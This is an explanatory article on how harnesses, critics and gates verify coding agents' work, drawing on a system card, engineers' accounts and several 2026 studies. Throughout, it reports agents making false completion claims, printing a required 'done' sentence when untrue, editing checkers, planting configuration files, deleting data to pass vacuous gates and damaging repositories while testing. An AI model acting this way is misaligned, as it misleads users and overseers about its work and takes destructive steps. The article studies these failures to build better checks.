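Even a sound review can lose its value if the person reads only the lead agent's account of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, acknowledges that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them. A near-final draft of the card's alignment section left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, found the omission when Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with the company's internal discussions, though it judged the draft honest.

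Anthropic called this review "broadly reasonable" and promised to cover multi-agent settings in future assessments. It did not say how often the behaviour occurred. The finding fits the delegation experiment by Smyth and colleagues, in which lead agents hardly ever mentioned the gaps their subagents had left. A harness can avoid part of the problem by showing the user the reviewer's own text next to the lead agent's summary.

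The system card also includes a score for false completion claims. Anthropic had other models probe Opus 5 in about 3,200 simulated investigations, and Mythos 5 scored Opus 5's behaviour. The result is an average score, not a share of work reports, so it can't be compared with the 37% that Yang and colleagues found.

According to the card, Opus 5 misled users about as often as, or less often than, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic highlights large reductions in deception, important omissions and failure to disclose bad or lazy behaviour, but doesn't list false completion claims among them.

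Other parts of the card suggest that the problem remains. People who tried the model before release complained of overconfident, unsupported claims, which the model often retracted later. Some outside testers said it did less than they had asked. Anthropic found cases in the training records where Opus 5 submitted a program without running it. In one, its private reasoning was "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust."

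When Anthropic gave Opus 5 existing data-analysis projects with planted flaws, it identified the problem every time. This is encouraging for its use as a reviewer, but the projects were small, the errors were obvious, and Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did equally well.

### Getting an agent to go through with the review

Greenblatt first tried to stop agents from finishing early by instructing them to work thoroughly and resist the urge to stop, but they often ignored these instructions. An exit checklist, which made the agent review whether it had followed its instructions, helped somewhat. The checklist helped more when it also required the agent to start a reviewer.

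Greenblatt added a stop hook, a script that runs when an agent tries to finish, because agents did not follow the checklist properly without one. The hook sent the agent back to the checklist and let it exit only after it printed a set sentence saying, roughly, that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through every item. The hook had no way to check whether this was true, and agents sometimes printed the sentence when it was plainly false.

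Agents found other ways around the process. They fixed some of the problems raised at one step, then hurried through the rest, so Greenblatt had to make them restart the checklist from the top. They recorded faults instead of fixing them. They also treated any hint of urgency, or a budget, as an excuse to stop, and he suggests setting budgets higher than one would otherwise want. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes a milder form of this early stopping in a later model, which occasionally cut its work short in very long sessions, most often when the harness displayed a countdown of its remaining tokens.

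It also helped to have a different agent decide whether the work was finished. A planning agent split the project into smaller tasks, reviewed each worker's work and created a new task for anything missing. A new worker with a fresh context could pick up that task.

How thorough the checklist should be depended on the model. Opus 4.6 wasted so much time on a very thorough checklist that its overall performance fell, but without one it often skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist and had the orchestrator run separate checks. He says this setup mostly fixed the problem of unfinished work, but made runs slower and the output more bloated.

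Where the problems were worst, he estimates that tailored prompts and reviews resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of a related one. He doubts that a general-purpose system would have done as well without a person who understood the particular failure.

### Agreeing on "done" before writing code

The arguments over "future work" arose after Greenblatt's agents had stopped. The engineer at Anthropic had the agents settle what counted as finished before they wrote any code. The system used three agents and worked in stages called sprints:

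1. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. For the game maker, it listed 16 features spread over ten sprints. The engineer told it to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would carry through into everything built on it.
2. Before each sprint, the generator, which wrote the code, drafted a "sprint contract" covering what it would build and how to verify it. It then exchanged files with the evaluator until the two agreed.
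3. The generator built that part of the application, assessed its own work and handed it over.
4. The evaluator operated the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a web browser. It also tested the interfaces between parts of the program and the state of the database.
5. The evaluator graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each had a minimum score. If any one fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed account of what was wrong.

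Separate minimums for each criterion prevent a strength in one area from hiding a failure in another. For example, an application that scores 9 out of 10 on three criteria and 2 on functionality averages 7.25, which seems respectable, but it would fail any sensible minimum for functionality.

Writing the contract before the work starts also matters, because it isn't yet clear which parts will be difficult, so the generator has less reason to leave them out. If the generator later calls a missing feature a limitation, the evaluator can check that claim against the contract. Neither account tests this, but it would address the excuses that Greenblatt's reviewers accepted.

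The agent under review writes the first draft of the contract's criteria, so if it proposes easy ones and the evaluator doesn't object, the sprint can pass without meeting the specification. The specification may also differ from what the user wanted, since the planner wrote it from a sentence or two.

### An evaluator that excused the faults it found

Claude was a poor tester in early runs. As the evaluator, it found real problems but explained them away as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs.

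The engineer recalibrated the evaluator by reading its logs, looking for verdicts that a person would have disagreed with, and rewriting its instructions to address them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds. In earlier work on web page design, the engineer had also given the evaluator scored examples with detailed breakdowns, to bring its scoring closer to the engineer's own and keep it consistent between rounds.

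Anthropic's engineer found it much easier to tune a separate evaluator to be critical than to make a generator critical of its own work. The tuned evaluator still missed small layout faults, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features. The account gives no error rates from before or after the tuning, and no figure for how often the evaluator rejected sound work.

Greenblatt attributes his reviewers' mistakes partly to their gullibility and partly to misleading write-ups of the work. The early evaluator had found the faults, so its main weakness was judging how much they mattered. The minimum scores could not correct this, because the evaluator assigned the scores itself.

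One remedy is to separate finding faults from deciding which ones matter. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* similarly suggests asking a code reviewer to report every finding, then filtering the findings in a separate pass, because a model asked only for serious issues may take the instruction literally and report less. Whoever does the filtering can then see any fault that the reviewer would have excused.

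### What the extra cost bought

The full system cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent working from the same request. The engineer could move a character and play in the full system's game maker, but not in the single agent's. The full system's version still had faults, such as a character that overlapped the platform it landed on and a wall too high to jump.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The full system also had a planner, a much longer specification, a guide to visual design and far more computing time. The grading criteria may also have helped before the evaluator applied them. In the web design work, both agents received the criteria, and even the first drafts, which the evaluator had not yet commented on, were noticeably better than pages made without any such prompt. A fairer test would give a single agent the same specification, criteria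 and budget.

More rounds of review did not always improve the result. The engineer ran 5 to 15 rounds for each web page and regularly preferred a middle version over the last one. The pages also tended to grow more complicated as the generator responded to feedback.

When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer simplified the system by removing one component at a time. An earlier attempt to cut many at once had given worse results and left it unclear which parts mattered. The new version had no sprints, and the evaluator ran only after the generator had finished building. Anthropic used it to build a browser-based music production program, which took about four hours and cost $124.

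The evaluator still found substantial gaps. In its first review, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, though the specification called for both. In its second, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. Someone looking at a screenshot could easily have counted recording as finished. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music itself, because Claude can't hear.

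The engineer concluded that the evaluator was "unnecessary overhead" for tasks that Opus 4.6 could handle reliably alone. It was still worthwhile for tasks near the limit of the model's abilities, though Opus 4.6 could handle harder tasks than Opus 4.5. It is hard to know in advance which kind of task one has, since an agent's confident report is poor evidence that it needed no help. A team could run the evaluator on a random sample of its supposedly easy tasks and have a person check the faults it reports. If the evaluator rarely finds a real fault, the team can drop it for those tasks.

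### Who controls the review

The accounts differ in how much of the review the author controls.

| Arrangement | Who starts the reviewer | Who writes its instructions | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author agent calls its own reviewer | The author agent | The author agent | The user, but the author may pass on only part of the request |
| Greenblatt's orchestrator runs separate checks | The orchestrator | Greenblatt | The user's request, divided into tasks by a planning agent |
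| Anthropic's sprint evaluator | The harness | The engineer | The engineer sets the four grading criteria, and the agents agree on each contract |
| Mythos 5's review of the system card | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's staff, who asked for a fair summary of internal findings |

The harness should start the reviewer, because a coding agent may skip the review to finish sooner. That is the simplest problem to solve. The coding agent could still give the reviewer weak instructions, so someone else should write those too. The reviewer also needs the user's original request, because the coding agent's version may leave out the parts that the agent didn't do.

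The system card review is an exception. Anthropic's staff had written the draft, and they also started the reviewer, instructed it and set its standard, but the reviewer still found two significant shortfalls. One was that the draft understated how often, in internal measurements, Opus 5 made confident claims and then retracted them.

In that review, it probably helped that Anthropic asked Mythos 5 directly to look for misrepresentations and omissions, let it compare the draft with internal discussions that weren't written for the review, and asked it to avoid reading earlier reviews of this kind. An author's control over a review therefore seems less harmful when the author wants to find the faults and gives the reviewer independent records. But outsiders still have to take some of this on trust, because they can't see those records or the draft that Mythos 5 read.

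### Later advice to remove verification steps

Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 recommends removing explicit verification instructions, including "use a subagent to verify". It says the model already checks its own work, so such instructions waste tokens without improving quality. It also recommends removing older harness components that add separate verification steps. To keep costs down, the guide offers a sample instruction telling the model not to use subagents to double-check its own work.

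By contrast, the guide to Fable 5, a more capable model from the same generation, says that separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than self-critique. It suggests using them at regular intervals on long tasks to compare the work with the specification. It also recommends telling the model to check each claim in a progress report against a tool result. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to provoke them, but publishes no figures.

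Task length may explain part of the difference, because the Fable 5 advice is for long runs. The Opus 5 guide also praises how well the model works when one agent writes and another verifies, so it doesn't reject separate verifiers altogether. Its advice makes most sense for instructions that tell the writing agent to repeat checks it already does. Removing an independent check is harder to justify where a false report would have serious consequences, given how often Opus 5 overstated its reading in the experiments by Smyth and colleagues.

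Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to assume that a technique naming a specific model was measured on that model, and to retest it before using it with another. The newer Opus 5.5 has its own guide, and the overview does not list verification among the differences from Opus 5. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 do have specific guidance on verifying coding tasks.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. A team that makes similar cuts should compare a sample of the agent's work reports with its trajectories before and after the change, because an evaluation that scores only the code would not detect a rise in false completion claims.

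## Seventeen ways of adding verification, compared

Greenblatt and the engineer at Anthropic each adjusted one system until it worked, so neither could tell how much the reviewer had contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, adding 17 forms of verification to a harness one at a time and measuring how many tasks seven coding models solved with each. A separate critic did best on average, increasing the share of tasks solved by 4 to 10 percentage points and raising costs by at most a quarter. Asking agents to check their own work usually helped less, and the benefit varied a lot between models.

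### Tasks, trials and costs

Zhang and colleagues used parts of two automatically graded coding benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of command-line tasks, such as configuring a web server or translating an old program into Python. SWE-bench Verified is the collection of GitHub issues that Li used to test judges.

The researchers chose 31 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks after a trial run with four of the models, to balance tasks that those models usually, sometimes or rarely solved. They also picked 30 SWE-bench issues, spread evenly by how long a person would need for the fix, and adjusted that set after seeing the models' results. Each model was to attempt each task three times under each design. Most of the published gains are multiples of about 1.2 points, which fits 28 or 29 tasks per benchmark rather than 31 and 30, so a few tasks probably dropped out. If so, each design had about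 600 attempts on each benchmark, with fewer than 90 by any one model.

With no added verification, the models, from Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and MiniMax, solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench attempts and 70.9% of the SWE-bench attempts. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra solves 87.4% of the full benchmark. A stronger model like this may well gain less from a critic, because it has fewer failures to fix.

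Cost means the price of all tokens used by the coding agent and the critic, including revisions after the review. It excludes waiting time. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, whose output costs $1.19 per million tokens, compared with $5.37 for the two most expensive coding models. A team whose critic costs as much as its coding agent would probably pay more than the costs reported here.

### Instructions, reminders, gates and critics

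The 17 designs fall into four layers, according to when they act.

**Initial instructions** go into the prompt before work starts. They tell the agent to run its changes as a user would, read the real output and fix anything wrong. One version puts them in the system prompt, which holds the harness's standing instructions, and the other adds them to the user's request.

**Reminders** arrive while the agent works, either after each edit or after every third turn once editing has begun, up to four times per run. Without prompting, agents made a recognisable check after only 6.2–13.6% of their editing turns, before the next edit or the end of the run. Including checks made in the same turn as the edit raises the range to 7.3–16.5%.

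One reminder design changed agents' behaviour greatly, with agents running a check within two turns of 58 to 72% of the reminders, but it raised accuracy by only 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench and lowered it by 0.3 points on SWE-bench. Agents can respond to a reminder by checking the wrong thing. In a run with periodic reminders, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to fix a document's layout by replacing words with permitted synonyms. It confirmed that the document compiled but missed that some of its replacements broke the rules.

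**Completion gates** act when the agent tries to stop. The harness sends one message, lets the agent continue, and then accepts its next attempt to finish. Five of the eight designs ask the agent to reread or run its work. The other three reject the work with the message "An automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete." No such check has taken place, and the agent gets this message even if its work is correct. None of the eight designs runs its own test of the work, which a gate outside the agent's control would do.

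After a rejection, agents typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps, compared with 4 to 6 when asked to inspect their changes. They changed files in 86 to 96% of the rejected runs, which helps explain why rejection is so expensive.

**Independent review** brings in the critic, which checks the work before the harness accepts it and returns any objections to the agent.

| Layer | Designs | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench (points) | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench |
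|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Gates that ask for a check | 5 | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.13× (one design) | 1.20× (one design) |
| Gates that reject the work | 3 | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

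Each gain is an average over the seven models, and each cost is a multiple of the cost without added verification. Some reminders and instructions saved money. With reminders, agents produced 14 to 25% less output on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because they caught mistakes before building on them.

An agent can also damage its work by testing on the thing it is about to deliver. One task was to set up a server that publishes two branches of a code repository. After a gate prompted it to recheck, Kimi pushed test content to both branches and left it there. Qwen3.7-Max, checking its work under the initial instructions, deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the script that published the pages. It rebuilt the setup but still failed. Both models had passed the task in a run without added verification.

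### What the critic is told to do

With its fresh context, the critic hasn't spent an hour coming to believe that the work is right, and unlike the judges that decide by reading, it can run commands in the live workspace. Its prompt sets out three steps:

1. List every requirement in the task and weight it from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (core). The critic must also ask where a solution that looks right could still be wrong, and give that point a weight of 3.
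2. Check each item by running the work through the command, page or test that a user would use. The critic must work out the expected answer from the task, not by calling the agent's own code. If a check crashes, the critic has to repair it and run it again.
3. Approve the work only if a check has shown that it meets the requirements. The critic must first consider whether a wrong answer could have passed the same check, and whether it has repeated the agent's own mistake.

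The prompt forbids the critic to change the work, so the critic puts its test files in a temporary folder. The prompt also tells the critic not to look for the hidden grading tests. The verdict lists each requirement with the check the critic ran and the result. If the critic can't check a requirement, it must mark it "unverified" and say why.

If the critic approves, the run ends. If it objects, the agent receives the unmet requirements and revises the work, but in the standard design the harness accepts the revision without a second review.

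### Two faults that the critic found

In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a regular expression, a search pattern for text, to pick out dates from log lines that also contain an IP address. In the run without a critic, the agent finished with all 39 of its own tests passing. The tests that Zhang and colleagues print all put the address before the date. The pattern also required that order, although the task did not, and the grader failed it.

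In the run with a critic, the agent also declared the work finished, but the critic then tried the pattern on the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1" and it matched nothing. The critic reported that the work met seven of its eight requirements and explained that the pattern had failed because the date came before the address. The agent's first repair failed on a similar line, so it kept debugging. The version that passed checked for an address anywhere in the line before extracting the date.

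The other repair was in a task to translate a COBOL program into Python so that both versions wrote identical data files. Qwen3.7-Max finished the translation and reported success. The critic then ran both programs on a payment larger than the account's balance. COBOL stored the balance in a ten-character field with no room for a sign, but the Python version put a minus sign in front of it. The extra character made the accounts file 103 bytes long instead of 102 and shifted everything after the balance.

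The agent reproduced the difference, removed the sign and confirmed in three tests that the files matched, and the grader passed the result. In the run without a critic, the agent had also compared its output with the original program's, using valid and invalid transactions, and reported that all the files matched. That run failed because the grader found a mismatch in the accounts file.

In both tasks the agents had tested a good deal before finishing. The critic added an input they hadn't tried and output showing the failure. For the COBOL task it could also run the original program to get reliable expected outputs, which most new features don't have.

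An agent could also find the first fault without a separate critic. In another run, a gate rejected MiniMax's pattern without giving a reason, and the agent wrote more tests, tried a date before an address and fixed the problem itself. For this fault, the critic's advantage over the gate was that it showed the agent where to look.

Finding a fault also doesn't help if the agent has no time left to fix it. GLM-5.2 had to write code that cleans up after cancelled jobs. The critic showed that the clean-up did not finish, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent completed a repair.

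### What to show the critic and where to point it

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of critic, each in two versions. One version saw only the agent's changes, and the other also saw the full trajectory, which includes the agent's reasoning. A task-first critic builds its checklist from the task alone. A claim-guided critic also goes through the changes one by one, examining the assumptions behind each one and what it could break. Wherever the agent claims success, skips a check or settles an ambiguity by guessing, it adds an item to its checklist and tries to prove the agent wrong.

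| Critic | Material | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-guided | Changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task-first | Changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Claim-guided | Changes and trajectory | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Task-first | Changes and trajectory | +9.5 | +3.9 |

Task-first review had the larger gain in three of the four pairings, by 1.0 to 1.5 points, and the smaller gain in the fourth, by 2.2 points. One of those three results depends on the baseline. On Terminal-Bench, the claim-guided critic that saw only changes had a baseline of 56.8%, while every other design had 55.1%. Its final accuracy was slightly higher than its task-first counterpart's, at 62.7% compared with 62.0%, so by final accuracy each approach leads in two pairings.

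The two kinds of critic may not differ much in practice, because both must list every requirement, run the work and distrust the agent's account. The claim-guided prompt mostly adds more places to look.

Giving the critic the trajectory helped in three of the four coding comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, and hurt in the fourth by 2.7. It also made the critic 29 to 43% more expensive to run. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes, partly because of a third benchmark, VisualBench, which has 18 tasks such as building a game or an interactive 3D scene. In blind comparisons, staff from a company data team judged each result against one made without added verification. Results from critics that saw only the changes had a net preference (wins minus losses) of 21 to 24 points, compared with 13 to 22 when the critics also saw the trajectory.

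Most of that preference comes from one model. Qwen3.8-Max scored between 71 and 92 points with the four critics, and without it the averages fall to between 4 and 13. The critics that saw only changes still do better, but by less when the critic had to look at the rendered result.

How a reviewer uses the trajectory may matter more than whether it has one. In *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) hide the original issue from the model at one stage of the review, so it has to infer the problem from the patch and an edited trajectory. The model then compares its answer with the real issue, and a mismatch suggests that the agent fixed the wrong thing. With the full method, GPT-5-mini solved 63.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues, up from 56.2%, and MiniMax-2.5 solved 79.4%, up from 75.8%. The full method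 also includes a second stage that rebuilds the agent's reasoning, so these gains don't isolate the effect of hiding the issue.

### More rounds and more critics

A harness can repeat the review after each revision or have several critics examine the same version. Zhang and colleagues tried both on Terminal-Bench with the claim-guided critic that saw only the changes.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
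|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

Four critics did almost as well as four rounds and cost 19% less. The reviews cost about the same in both setups, roughly $0.14 per attempt, but with four critics the agent received all the objections together and revised once. If the measured gains are real, then compared with a single review, each extra task solved cost about $5 with four critics and $9 with four rounds.

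The averages hide large differences between models. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%. The one clear advantage of extra rounds is that the revised work is checked, whereas with several critics and a single round, the harness accepts it unchecked.

Any one critic can send the work back, so adding critics also makes it more likely that correct work is rejected. If each critic wrongly rejected 10% of correct work, independently of the others, four critics would send back 34% of it. But the four would probably make some of the same mistakes, because they are copies of one model with the same prompt. They would then reject less correct work than independent critics would, but also find fewer new faults.

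Using different models might not remove the overlap in errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater among more accurate models.

Extra reviewers may also add little if they can't run anything. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 105 programming problems with reviewers that only read the code. The model solved 77% alone, 77% with one reviewer and 75% with two. It solved 87% when a second model challenged a reviewer's comments before the code's author saw them. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agents had full access to tools, the same arrangement solved 75.2% of issues and used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the agent alone, which solved 71.6%.

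### Which differences are too small to rely on

Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error, but other work allows a rough estimate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks without changing anything between runs. The share of tasks solved typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run. They calculate that detecting a real 2-point improvement takes about nine runs (4,500 attempts) per agent, whereas Zhang and colleagues have about 600 attempts per design.

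If results in the two studies vary by similar amounts, the difference between two designs' averages has a margin of error of about ±4 points due to chance alone. For a single model, the margin is about ±10 points. Using different tasks would add uncertainty.

By that standard, the critics' gains on Terminal-Bench are probably real. Their gains on SWE-bench are close to the margin, though the direction is fairly consistent. Of the 56 combinations of model and critic version across both benchmarks, 45 show a gain, six no change and five a loss. But nearly all the designs share the same baseline runs, so the 56 results are not independent. If a model was unlucky in those runs, all those designs would look better than they are. All 17 designs show an average gain on Terminal-Bench, which could mean that any prompt to check helps a little or that the baseline happened to be low.

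Comparing the critics with the rejecting gates avoids most of this problem, because a low baseline would raise the gains of both. On Terminal-Bench, the four critics gained 7.7 points on average and the three rejecting gates 4.0. Averaging several designs narrows the margin of error to about 2 points, so the critics' advantage is probably real for these tasks. On SWE-bench, the averages are about the same, at 5.4 and 5.2. The critics' average there also depends heavily on Kimi, which gained 14 to 21 points with them. Without Kimi, the critics average 1.9 to 4.8 points and the rejecting gates 4.8 to 6.7. The critics have a clearer advantage in cost on SWE-bench, where rejection made runs about 50% more expensive.

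These differences are all too small to rely on:

- task-first and claim-guided review, which differ by at most 2.2 points
- reviews with and without the trajectory, which differ by at most 2.7 points
- one critic and four, or one round and four, which differ by about 3 points
- almost any result for a single model, such as Kimi's loss from a second round

The best of 17 designs is also likely to look better than it is, because the top result has probably had some luck. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes three changes to a small coding agent that came out ahead in early tests. On new tasks, the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none passed the study's test for an improvement. Luck can also distort comparisons based on only a few runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran pairings of agents and models 52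 times each on one machine-learning task. Comparisons based on three runs would have put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

The graders are another source of some doubt. An audit described in *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and fixing them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points. Zhang and colleagues used the corrected version. In one of the faulty tasks, according to Terminal-Bench (2026), the instructions specified one database's dialect but the tests required another's. A critic that correctly judged work by those instructions would have appeared to approve wrong work.

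### More tasks solved, but how many false claims accepted?

The study reports how many tasks were solved, but not how often the critic approved wrong work or rejected correct work. Very different rates of these errors could produce the same score.

Suppose an agent gets 55 of 100 tasks right, and a critic raises this to 65 without harming any correct work. The critic might have objected to 15 of the 45 wrong results and approved the other 30, or objected to 40 and approved only 5. In either case, the agent repaired 10 of the results the critic objected to. A reviewer deciding what to merge would much prefer the critic that objected to 40, because it leaves a warning on 30 of the 35 results that are still wrong.

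The first case is at least plausible. Most of the reviewers that Cuadron and Gupta tested could run their own tests but still accepted 77 to 95% of wrong implementations. If 45 of 100 attempts were wrong, a critic that caught only 23% of them would add about 10 points, provided its objections always led to a successful repair. So even the largest gain in the study doesn't show that the critic catches most false completion claims. With the best-scoring critic on Terminal-Bench, 35% of attempts still failed.

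To measure this, the researchers would need to compare the critic's first verdict with the grader's result on the same unrevised work. The harness could also run a final review after the repair and pass any remaining objections to the user.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) measured fault detection directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services and wrote tests for them. A second instance of the same model, with a fresh context, wrote its own tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average, and the verifier's caught 95.4%.

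The builder had usually handled the difficult cases correctly but hadn't tested them, so its tests would have missed a later change that broke them. For example, its code correctly avoided charging a user twice if they retried a payment after logging in again, but no test covered this.

Most of the verifier's detections came from tests written before it saw the code. However, a verifier that saw the code from the outset caught 93.7% of the faults, compared with 90.6% for one that never saw it. As with task-first and claim-guided review, whether the verifier starts from the specification or the code seems to matter less than having a second look at all. A verifier from another company, GPT-5.5, caught no more than the builder's own tests. Sion and April tried only one such model, so this may reflect how well GPT-5.5 did the job rather than the value of using models from different companies.

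The verifier's tests were also occasionally wrong. Only 0.7% of them required something that a correct program need not do, but a release must pass every test, so one wrong test is enough to block it. All 15 programs tested were correct, but the verifier's tests would still have blocked 8 of them after the researchers corrected an error in their own test runner.

Here the false rejects did no harm, because the builder could dispute an objection, and every final program remained correct. But agents don't always dispute bad objections. In one of Qiu and Gill's cases, the task was to add one option to a tool that writes tables. A reviewer asked what would happen if someone called the reading function separately, which had nothing to do with the request, and the second model let the question stand. The agent added a reading function and removed a setting that other code relied on, and its patch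 failed the hidden tests. Without review, the same model had solved the task with a 24-line change.

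## Gates that never read the agent's account

In most of the designs that Zhang and colleagues tested, the harness accepted whatever the agent submitted after a recheck or a critic's objection, so the agent still made the final decision. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) suggests how unreliable an agent's final judgment can be. Of 45 failed runs, 35 ended with a final report, and in all 35 reports the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of them, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its work, such as a fault in its own test setup. The tests it had dismissed later failed in grading.

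Bhardwaj and colleagues built an open-source harness, Bounded Loops, in which nothing the agent writes about its work can affect whether a task counts as done. The harness's reliability therefore depends on the quality of its checks, many of which turned out to have gaps.

### Worker, gate and budget

A bounded loop has three parts. The worker is the agent, which changes files in a workspace. The gate is a program that reads those files and returns a verdict. The budget limits how many attempts the worker gets and how long they may take. The harness runs the worker and then the gate. If the gate passes the work, the task is done. If not, the worker tries again. If the budget runs out before the gate passes the work, the harness records that the run halted without success.

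Bhardwaj and colleagues call a gate independent of the worker if it meets three conditions:

- The gate and the worker are separate objects.
- The gate's input excludes the worker's transcript, which includes any claim to have finished.
- The worker cannot write to the gate's code.

A validation step in the same repository as the work is common, but it meets only the first condition. An agent can change the code and the check in one commit, and the validation step often receives the agent's summary as part of its input.

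To enforce the third condition, whoever writes a loop lists in advance the files that the worker must not touch, such as the gate's code and its reference data. The harness scans the workspace after every turn and stops the run if a listed file has changed. The list also determines how an unreadable file is handled. If the worker was supposed to produce the file, the gate rejects the work and the worker tries again. If the file is the gate's reference data, another attempt can't help, so the run ends with an error.

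A gate that ignores the agent's account can also be a model. *StateAct* (2026) describes one for agents that operate ordinary computer applications. It receives the task and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing. It must find the deliverable that the task names, such as a saved spreadsheet, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. After a rejection, the agent can fix the fault, for up to three rounds. The agent can't persuade this gate with its own account, but the gate can still make the mistakes that models ordinarily make.

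The budget in Bounded Loops can also end a run early when several attempts in a row change nothing. In a test with a limit of ten attempts and a cut-off after three unproductive ones, a run in which the worker changed nothing ended after three attempts. At first, the harness checked the time limit only between attempts, so a loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300. Once Bhardwaj and colleagues enforced the time limits, they found that most were unworkable. In 65 of their 69 loops, the worker had 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but the median turn by a real agent took 48 seconds.

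Several loops can form the steps of a larger job, in which a failure at a later step reopens an earlier one. Such a job stops after at most (R + 1) × M attempts, where R is the number of times the job may reopen earlier steps and M is the sum of the steps' attempt limits. A job with five steps, a limit of ten attempts per step and two reopenings could therefore take up to 150 attempts. R must be a single limit for the whole job, because with separate limits two steps could keep reopening each other forever.

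### What "done" proves

The harness never relies on the worker's word to decide that a task is done. It can mark a task as done at only one point in its procedure, and only if the gate has just returned a pass. It logs the gate's verdict before reaching that point, and no condition in the procedure depends on the worker's transcript. So if a run ends as done, the log contains a passing verdict for every step, whatever the worker claimed. Anyone with a copy of the run's folder can confirm this without rerunning the work.

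Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the design on workers that cheat. One declared completion without changing anything, one edited the checker, and one planted a configuration file to change which tests would run. None of these three reached "done". A fourth deleted the file it was supposed to repair. Whether that succeeds depends on the gate, because the proof shows that a passing verdict exists, not that it is right.

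The proof also relies on the worker being unable to write outside its workspace, but agents are not always confined this way. When the researchers asked one commercial agent to create a file in its current directory, it created the file in a scratch directory elsewhere and reported "Created and verified". This did no harm, but an agent that can do this could in principle write to the gate or the log. A team that wants the guarantee needs the operating system to confine the agent.

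Each log entry contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. But the last entry, which records the outcome, has no later entry to protect it, so someone has to keep a copy of its hash elsewhere. For four releases, the software didn't write these hashes at all, so the chain described in the theorem did not exist.

The three conditions also don't make the gate's mistakes independent of the worker's. If one model writes both a calendar program and its gate, it may forget 29 February in both. The gate would then pass the faulty program, even though it is a separate object that the worker can't influence. In related work by the same researchers, two instances of one model worked in sequence, and both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. That experiment paired two workers, so it is only weak evidence of how often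 a worker and a gate would make the same mistake.

### Two ways for a strict gate to pass anything

Some gates pass when the thing they should check is missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this vacuity, a term from formal verification. In one of their loops, the worker had to repair a set of financial transactions that did not add up. The gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty set meets both requirements, because debits and credits are both zero and no transaction lacks a category. Deleting all the transactions was therefore the quickest way to pass. The worker's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not check for deletions.

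The fault in such a gate is that a statement about every item in a collection is true when the collection is empty. Reading the gate line by line doesn't reveal this, because both requirements are correct. A gate for code has the same fault if it requires that no test fail but doesn't require that any test run.

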